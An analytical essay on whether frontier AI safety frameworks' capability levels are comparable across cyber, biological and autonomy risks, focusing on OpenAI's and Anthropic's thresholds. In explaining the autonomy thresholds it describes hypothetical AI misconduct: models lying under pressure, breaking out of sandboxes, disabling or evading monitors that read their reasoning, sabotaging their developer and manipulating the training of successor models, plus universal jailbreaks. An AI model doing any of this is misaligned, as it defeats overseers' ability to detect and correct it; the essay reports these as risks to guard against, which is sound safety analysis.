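# Are AI capability levels consistent across cyber, biological and autonomy risks?

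## What a capability level is, and what would make two levels comparable

An AI capability level is a ranked grade for what an AI model can do in one class of serious risk, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network. Companies that train the most advanced models began publishing such grades in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies promised such policies around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had published one by December 2025, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. Public bodies use grades too. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025),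 a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, agree to define measurable "risk tiers" for their models. Threat-intelligence firms grade attacks in which criminals and spies use AI.

Microsoft's framework, as METR quoted it in 2025, applies four levels (low, medium, high and critical) to three kinds of capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is "low" if it refuses the relevant questions or repeats public information, and "medium" if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. It is "high" if it meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a general scientific education with a known one. For cyberattacks, a model is "high" if it meaningfully helps attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive operations. For autonomy, it is "high" if it can complete several days' worth of general human work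 by itself, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level.

One definition of "high" concerns a weapon, one an attack, and one a quantity of labour. The definitions do not establish that the three dangers are about the same size, although someone who hears that a model is "high" in all three will probably assume so.

### Thresholds, triggers and uplift

A threshold is the boundary of a level, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator says it will act. The trigger is the link between crossing that boundary and a required response. The developer might have to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it) more closely, restrict who can use the model, or delay its release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of large AI developers, calls this an "if-then" structure.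 The structure is attractive because companies need not pay for safeguards before a danger exists, and have less excuse for adding them late.

The same survey found that frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model with no further protection. An acceptable deployment threshold concerns residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A company can therefore release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if safeguards reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.

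Most developers grade a model's capability rather than its risk, and leave the harm implicit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says risk thresholds would be a more direct foundation for decisions, but cites the lack of historical data and the chance of unprecedented failures as obstacles. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) observed that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential effects in the world. There are exceptions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) classes Google DeepMind's cyber threshold as based on added expected harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" without crossing it.

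Many levels depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm compared with a stated baseline of other tools. The choice of baseline can decide the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a model with whatever was currently available, including models whose weights anyone can download. If a new model is exactly as helpful to an attacker as a free one released last year, its uplift may be large compared with the tools of 2023 but is zero compared with today's. A moving baseline also permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk and none crosses a threshold, but the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline prevents this, though it may leave a careful developer holding back a model while less careful rivals sell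 an equivalent one.

### The three domains

A domain is a class of risk that a scheme grades separately. Most schemes group biological weapons with chemical ones, and many also include radiological and nuclear ones. The fear in the biological domain is that a model could supply specialist knowledge, identify new agents or improve production methods, so that people with few resources could do what only a few well-resourced groups could do before. The cyber domain covers finding software vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, and running attacks, above all against critical infrastructure. Both domains have a history that analysts can reason from. Autonomy has much less of one, and in 2025 the Forum described its risks as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment.

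The term "autonomy" also covers several capabilities. One is AI research automation, where a model does or greatly speeds up the work of building better AI. Another is self-replication, where a model copies itself to other servers and finds the money to keep running. A third is acting against its operators' wishes, for instance by hiding what it is doing from the people who supervise it. A model could easily do one of these things without the others; for example, it might do most of a research engineer's job but never resist being switched off.

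Developers differ in which parts of autonomy they grade. In the policies that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collected, Amazon graded only automated AI research, while Magic, a company that builds coding models, graded research and replication separately. Meta graded neither, and treated automated research as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities. xAI put its autonomy concerns under "loss of control" and set a limit requiring a model to lie under pressure less than half the time on a particular honesty benchmark. That limit measures a model's tendency to lie rather than its capabilities.

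People conflate four things when they call a model dangerous: capability, propensity, use and risk. A capability is what the model can do when a competent person tries to get it to, such as finding a flaw in a web server and writing the code to exploit it. A propensity is what the model tends to do; CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example. Use is what people have done with the model, which developers learn from incident reports, logs and malware found in circulation. Risk is the probability and severity of the resulting harm, and it depends on the other three as well as the safeguards, the number of would-be attackers and the state of the defences. A model that is mediocre at breaking into networks but available to a million people may therefore carry more risk than an excellent one used only by ten vetted testers. Under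 the EU *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories define their tiers by capability and may add propensities and risk estimates, so two companies could both comply and still be grading different things.

### What a ranking can carry

Levels are ranks, and the standard account of what one may do with ranks comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their values preserve their information. On a ratio scale, such as length, one may multiply every value by the same constant, as when converting inches to feet. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one may also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, one may replace every value *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is any increasing function, because this keeps the values in the same order.

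According to Stevens, a statistic suits a scale if it holds up under every change that the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any renumbering that keeps the order. The median passes this test because the middle case stays in the middle, but the mean fails. Suppose a developer releases two models one year, at levels 1 and 3, and two the next year, both at level 2. The average is 2 in both years. If the three levels are numbered 1, 2 and 10 instead, the averages are 5.5 and 2. If they are numbered 1, 9 and 10, the averages are 5.5 and 9. The models have not changed, yet the second year looks as dangerous as the first, then safer, then more dangerous. Differences between levels also depend on the numbering, since the step from the middle level to the top one is 1, 8 or 1.

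Stevens himself did not object to averaging ordinal scores. He noted that psychologists do it all the time, often with "fruitful results", and he thought a ban would serve no good purpose. He said the error grows as the steps become more unequal. This is a reasonable defence of averaging when the steps are roughly even, but a poor one for capability levels. Nobody has tried to make those steps even, and a single step may separate help with a known weapon from help with a new and more dangerous one.

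Ranking the levels within each domain does not show that cyber level 2 matches biological level 2. Someone could renumber biological levels 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3 and 4 without changing their order, and cyber level 2 would then share its number with the old biological level 1. Matching levels across domains requires a standard outside the rankings, such as a common measure of harm or a common rule about what the developer must do.

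### When the smaller risk gets the higher rank

Ranks can also go wrong when they combine two quantities into one. A risk matrix, for example, is a table that rates how often a harm occurs on one axis and how severe it is on the other, and assigns each cell a priority such as "medium" or "high". Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these tables can give a higher rating to a smaller risk.

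Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. But an ounce of fuel counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated "medium" overall and the second "high". Over a week the first leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, so the standard gives lower priority to the leak that loses about five times as much fuel.

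A better table would not fix this. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog exposition of the proof, explains that if risk is probability times impact, points of equal risk lie along a curve, which the straight edges of a table's cells can never match. Cox set some mild conditions, among them that every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one. For a table of three rows and three columns, only one colouring meets them: "low" wherever probability or impact falls in its bottom third, "high" where both are in the top third, and "medium" elsewhere. Even this table ranks some hazards wrongly. It rates a hazard with probability 0.32 and impact 0.95 as "low", although its risk is about 0.30, and one with 0.35 on both as "medium", although its risk is only about 0.12.

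Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices. He grants that they can mislead, but values them for producing timely results in a workshop and presenting data concisely. That seems right, but it supports using matrices to start a discussion, whereas Cox objects to using them to settle one.

Some capability levels combine frequency and severity, as a risk matrix does. Microsoft's "high" level for weapons covers either an expert with a novel threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one. There are few such experts and many people with a scientific education, but a novel weapon might do much more harm than a known one. If so, the level groups rare, severe harms with more common, milder ones. Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequency falls as severity rises, as it would here, and can then do worse than random choice. Microsoft may have good reasons to treat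 the two cases alike, but the shared label doesn't show that they are equally harmful.

A toy example compares the two domains by assigning each level an expected harm, which is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented.

| Level | Cyber: expected harm | Biological: expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
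| 2 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 900 |

Expected harm rises with level in both columns, so each scale is correctly ordered within its own domain. But the same level stands for different amounts of harm in the two domains. The cyber model is ten times as harmful as the biological one at level 1 and eight times as harmful at level 2, while at level 3 the biological model is fifteen times as harmful as the cyber one. Cyber level 1 is also worse than biological level 2. No single conversion factor can fix this, because the ratio changes size and then direction. Adding the ranks can even give the less harmful model the higher total. A model at cyber 3 and biological 2 has a total rank of 5 and an expected harm of 65, while a model at cyber 1 and biological 3 has a total rank of 4 and an expected harm of 910.

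### Three tests of comparability

"The same level" can mean at least three things, each with its own test. When the same level is assigned in different domains or by different raters, it passes the harm test if it implies similar expected harm each time, the response test if it triggers a similar response, and the evidence test if it rests on similar evidence.

A scheme can pass one test and fail another. The toy scheme fails the harm test badly, but it would pass the response test if level 3 required the developer to secure the weights and cancel the public release in both domains. OpenAI's framework is close to this in practice. It requires safeguards before deployment for a "High" model in any of its domains, yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its own definition of severe harm. The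 reverse may also be sensible. Two levels could carry equal harm but call for different responses, because defenders can use a model's hacking skill to find and repair flaws, while helping a novice to make a pathogen may have no comparable benefit.

The evidence test is the easiest to overlook. A rater may rely on written questions, simulations, or uplift studies that compare people working with and without the model. Some ratings are precautionary, meaning the developer assigns the level because it cannot rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing could not exclude that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. A cyber rating based on a model having broken into a test network is a different kind of finding, even if the level has the same name. The type of evidence can also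 differ within one company's policy. In 2025, xAI's biological criterion was that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, which measures its refusals. For cyber, the company relied on outside assessments that compared its models' skill with a human professional's.

Some schemes need none of these tests. If a developer uses its biological levels only to decide when to add biological safeguards, it needs only well-placed thresholds and adequate responses, and "level 2" can mean something different in cyber or at another company. The tests matter when someone compares levels across domains or developers, or treats them as equivalent. Examples include a board dividing one safety budget between cyber and biology, a legislator writing a single rule for every "critical" model, and a customer choosing between two developers by their published grades.

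## OpenAI: High and Critical in three domains

OpenAI grades its models at two levels, High and Critical, in three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, its name for AI research automation. The definitions come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, but they may change soon. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. OpenAI still used the 2025 cyber wording when it prepared its Astra model for release, and it rated its November 2026 models on the same two levels in the same three domains.

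Under the framework's general definitions, High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical capabilities create a real danger of a "qualitatively new threat vector" without a ready precedent. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says more plainly that High capabilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

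The three domains therefore share a minimum scale of harm. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it can describe a plausible way for AI to cause harm on that scale, and the harm is measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But the domains may differ in how far the harm exceeds that minimum and in how likely it is.

### The definitions

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual assistance that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and counterfactual assistance is help beyond what they would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which OpenAI describes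 as having high mortality and ease of transmission. A model is also Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by running whole attacks automatically on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by finding and exploiting, without human effort, flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A model equipped with tools is Critical if it can produce, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about) of every severity for many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from end to end against hardened targets, given only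 a high-level goal.

In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, measured against how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The early sign would be a superhuman research-scientist agent. The late sign would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

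OpenAI's framework sets no High or Critical level for much of what other developers call autonomy. The first version had a single category called "Model Autonomy", which the second version split up. Self-improvement kept its thresholds, but self-replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became "research categories" without thresholds. OpenAI explained that its accounts of how these capabilities could lead to severe harm were not yet mature enough. A High rating for self-improvement therefore does not indicate whether the model could replicate itself.

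### What High measures in each domain

The biological threshold depends on whom the model helps. A model that helps only experts with known weapons does not reach High, because OpenAI's worry at this level is that more people will be able to attempt an attack. The cyber threshold depends on how much of an attack the model can automate, and it doesn't specify an attacker. Here OpenAI worries about more of the attacks that already happen, perhaps enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The self-improvement threshold concerns the productivity of OpenAI's own staff rather than the abilities of attackers.

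The baselines differ too. The biological comparison uses a 2021 baseline, before ChatGPT existed, so it counts help from every chatbot since. The self-improvement comparison uses researchers in 2024, who already had chatbots, which makes it more demanding in that respect. Cyber High gives no date, only the word "existing", so a model that merely matches a free one that criminals already have could pass or fail depending on the year a rater has in mind. OpenAI does mention 2021 as an example when explaining how it decides whether to track a whole domain, but raters could reasonably disagree about whether that date also applies to cyber High.

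The term "reasonably hardened" is also unclear. A rater who pictures an ordinary company's network will give the rating sooner than one who pictures a bank's. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the thresholds as moderately worrying, and cyber as the most worrying.

The three High levels do not match on the harm test. OpenAI associates High in biology with a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks, but it associates High in self-improvement with no direct harm. High in self-improvement is a milestone suggesting that acceleration "may be beginning", and by then OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. This early warning is sensible, but it fits poorly with the general definition of High as something that amplifies an existing pathway to severe harm. The Critical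 levels look more alike, since all three describe catastrophes or the loss of the means to prevent them, though only the biology level gives a figure, "millions of deaths".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, makes the link between wording and harm look even looser. It has three tiers, and for cyber and biology the upper two largely repeat the wording of High and Critical. Yet the harms it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's bar is at least forty times higher in deaths and two hundred times higher in dollars. Other things being equal, a lower bar for harm should come with a lower bar for capability, but the capability descriptions are nearly the same. One of the few differences is that the cyber tier matching High refers to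 "small organizations", so unlike High, it specifies who gets the help.

The legal document also treats autonomy differently, grading it as loss of control. To reach the second tier, a model must work at roughly the level of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. An excellent research assistant that could not evade detection might therefore be High under OpenAI's other document but fall short of the corresponding tier in the legal one.

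### What each level requires

OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of protection. Security controls guard the model against theft and tampering, with measures such as encryption, strict limits on employees' access and outside audits. Misuse safeguards stop users from doing harm with the model. The model can refuse dangerous requests, monitors can catch people who get around the refusals, or the company can limit access to trusted users. Misalignment safeguards deal with a model that might cause harm by itself. OpenAI could show, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions, or that overseers would detect and stop a harmful action. The guidelines for High combine these protections differently in each domain.

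| Required at High | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse safeguards for external deployment | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

An overarching rule requires adequate safeguards for any High model before deployment. But the specific requirements, which staff would have to carry out, range from one kind of protection to all three, depending on the domain. A company could use a model that was High only in biology on a large scale internally without any misalignment safeguards, but it would need them to do the same with a model that was High in cyber.

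OpenAI says it treats cyber as special because a model that can hack and also act for long periods without direction might break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) or disable the monitoring, leaving OpenAI unable to track every other risk. This is a good reason, but it seems to apply to self-improvement too. A model doing a research engineer's work writes code for the systems that train and supervise its successors, so it could change those systems without hacking them. The framework does list a report on misalignment safeguards, for any model that is High in any domain, as a potential response to long-range autonomy. That would close much of the gap if OpenAI treated it as binding.

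At Critical, OpenAI's required responses are nearly the same across the three domains, so Critical comes close to passing the response test, while High does not. In each domain, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Biology adds a commitment to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. The Critical response is weaker because OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the revision only after disclosing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra.

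### If a rival releases the same capability without safeguards

OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires in a domain if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that domain without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

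The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model do little good when a terrorist can get the same help from another. But "more protective than the other AI developer" is a relative standard. If several companies adopted the clause, each could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, and a single reckless release would lower the standard for the rest. The requirement not to "meaningfully" raise overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met this requirement, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough to give it wide discretion.

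Under the clause, two domains that began with similar requirements at High could end up with different ones, even if the definitions of High stay the same. OpenAI rates biological capability against a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model rated High stays High whatever rivals release, but the safeguards OpenAI requires depend partly on those releases. Even without the clause, its safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. Any adjustment under the clause applies to one domain at a time, so if a competitor released a cyber model without safeguards, OpenAI could loosen what High requires in cyber and leave biology unchanged.

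### The first High ratings

OpenAI's models reached High in biology first, then in cyber, and then in self-improvement.

| Domain | First model rated High | Date | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | ChatGPT agent | Mid-2025 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Apparently |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra (first external release) | November 2026 | No |

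OpenAI first gave the High biological rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. When it released GPT-5 later in 2025, it treated the reasoning model in that family as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". According to OpenAI's explanation, preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published policies, the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

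Sources disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber capability, but it was probably Codex. By December 2025, the company was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from 5 March, calls that model the first "general purpose" one with safeguards for High cyber capability and says they build on the approach used for GPT-5.3 Codex. Sol can't have been first, because OpenAI released it in July. The phrase "general purpose" also suggests that a specialised model came earlier, and Codex is OpenAI's coding model, which AI Productivity dates to February. The confusion may come from OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, which mentioned Sol as one example of an earlier model rated High.

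It is less certain whether the cyber rating was precautionary, though OpenAI's wording hints that it was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" its models as High in cyber and biology, the same verb it used for GPT-5, where the rating was explicitly precautionary. The wording on self-improvement is firmer. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in that domain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the High threshold for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not. OpenAI calls Astra the first such model it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached that threshold earlier.

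OpenAI's precautionary ratings result from how it tests models. Each model first takes automated tests with pass marks that the company sets in advance. The biological tests ask about troubleshooting laboratory work and the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. OpenAI also uses biology results to rate chemical capability. Because the tests are proxies, a low score helps to rule out High, but OpenAI acknowledges that a high score does not establish it. A model may answer the questions well and still be unable to guide a novice through the work in a real laboratory. As models improve, OpenAI therefore loses evidence that they are below High before it gains evidence that they have reached it. It can commission slower studies, including laboratory work and tests by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and recommends a rating and safeguards,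 and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the group still cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI may treat it as having done so.

This is a reasonable policy when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard, but it makes High a poor measure of what models can do. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. By November 2026 the company had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra "meets" the same threshold. The label stayed the same although the evidence had changed considerably, so the scheme fails the evidence test even within a single domain. A yearly count of OpenAI's High models would therefore reflect the company's caution as well as any growth in the danger.

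The gap is likely to be wider between domains. Testers can have a model attack a copy of a hardened network and see whether it gets in, and a company can measure how much work its researchers finish. But nobody can ethically ask a novice to finish a biological weapon, so biological ratings will tend to rest on indirect evidence for longer, and a High rating in biology may more often mean only that the model might have the capability.

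### Dropping Low and Medium

The first version of the framework had two further levels, Low and Medium. OpenAI removed them in 2025 because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, meaning that nothing the company did depended on whether a model was Low or Medium. Levels that don't trigger any action still take effort to maintain, and they invite arguments about borderline cases that make no difference.

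The argument for keeping the lower levels is that people outside the company used them, or could have. With only High and Critical, neither a model that is nowhere near High nor one that is a month of training away from it has a public rating. A government planning its defences would want to know the difference. OpenAI partly meets this objection by promising to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. That helps OpenAI prepare but doesn't give the public an equivalent warning.

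The legal framework has since brought back a bottom tier, which is very wide. In cyber, it runs from help no better than public resources to "material technical assistance" with active operations that use known methods. A government would not learn much from this tier either. OpenAI was probably right that Low and Medium served no purpose as triggers, but it could have kept publishing how close each model came to High without calling the result a level.

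The High level is also very wide, ranging from a model that might just help a novice to one that falls barely short of Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology but is "not so confident that they don't". He says he would worry more if OpenAI had not already rated them Critical in cyber. The cyber rating is only partly reassuring. Stronger security protects the weights whichever domain prompted it, but a filter for malware requests will not block questions about pathogens.

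### Labels as instructions

The best defence of the scheme is to read High as an instruction, since OpenAI never offered it as a quantity of harm and describes the two levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". An employee who learns that a model is High in biology needs to know what must be in place before launch, not whether biological High is worse than cyber High. OpenAI's removal of Low and Medium fits this reading well, because only those levels required no action. The reading also explains why a precautionary rating can share a name with a confirmed one, as both require the same work from staff.

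The defence succeeds for Critical, where the instruction is to stop until an adequate standard exists. It is weaker for High, because the instruction depends on the domain. GPT-6.2 Astra is High in both biology and self-improvement. The specific guidelines for High in biology call for safeguards against malicious users before public release, while those for High in self-improvement call only for security controls. Readers therefore need to know both the label and the domain to look up what OpenAI has committed to do.

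## Anthropic: from shared safety levels to separate thresholds

Anthropic first used one set of levels for every kind of risk, then moved to separate thresholds over two and a half years. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL referred both to a class of models and to the safeguards those models needed, so each model had a single level, whichever risk determined it. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it explained when announcing version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

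Under a scheme like this, the same level always triggers the same response. But safeguards against one danger may be useless against another. If a model reaches ASL-3 because it could copy itself to other servers, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens will not stop it from doing so.

Anthropic began separating the domains in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL now referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. Self-replication, which had automatically triggered higher safety standards, became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of self-replication it had first considered required ASL-3. It also added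 a threshold for AI research in the October 2024 version.

By May 2025 the numbered levels in different domains no longer matched. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development.

| Threshold in May 2025 | What the model can do | Security standard | Further requirement |
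|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 standard for deployment |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve weapons development by a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 standard for deployment expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 | A case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
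| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI scales up | At least ASL-4 | A similar case expected |

Anthropic expected a "4" in weapons to require ASL-4 security, but a "4" in AI research required only ASL-3. It also worried about different threats in the two domains. At the lower weapons threshold, it worried that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards, more probably through a universal jailbreak (a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. In AI research, it worried that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

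Anthropic had already concluded in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new ASL by the time it had models at the level below. That seems right. Shared levels work well if models reach the same level in every domain at about the same time, or if one set of protections suits every domain, and Anthropic had no reason to expect either.

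### What remains of the levels

In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic stopped tying future capabilities to numbered levels. It had found ASL-3 affordable, but thought one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels alone. It could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but said this would undermine the policy's intent. It had also hoped that governments would act as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

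ASL-2 and ASL-3 remain as names for the protections on existing models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026 the company kept Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The label "ASL-3" therefore describes how Anthropic intends to protect a model, and only indirectly what the model can do. The protection may also have gaps. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters had not covered some conversations with contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

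### Four thresholds with different units

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. None has a number.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | AI can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
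| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to such weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that has extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and risk |
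| Automated research | AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, test alignment and safeguards, and publish the findings for outside review |

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns the help a model gives to people such as someone with an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the threshold concerns whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it would let the team manage the whole project without one.

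Anthropic measures automated research by staff or by speed. The staff criterion is met if models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The speed criterion is a doubling of the rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as making the progress in one year that would otherwise take two. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means a factor of 81 in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18.

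The doubling must hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools kept it constant, the threshold would not be met, even though the tools had doubled the rate compared with a world without them. The biological thresholds have no such condition, so help for a novice counts even if other obstacles keep the total number of attacks flat.

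### "Usage" means reliance

Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold". Usage matters for the misaligned AI threshold, which depends on how much people rely on a model and what they let it access, as well as on what it can do. The same model could fall below the threshold at a company where it drafts emails and above it at a laboratory where it writes the code that trains other models. It could also cross the threshold without improving if its operators gave it more access and checked its work less. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside large AI companies at first, because a model there could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

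Usage in this sense is different from malicious use. Even many documented crimes committed with Claude would not by themselves cross any of the four thresholds, though they might be good evidence of what the model can do.

A threshold based on reliance is hard to compare with one based on a weapon, but Anthropic has tried to relate the harms. Its February Risk Report gave priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of another global catastrophe by at least half. If that catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *pH*. Raising the probability to 1.5*p* adds 0.5*pH*, so the sabotage carries about half the catastrophe's expected harm. Developers seldom compare harms on a common measure in this way, although Anthropic's illustration leaves *p* and *H* unspecified.

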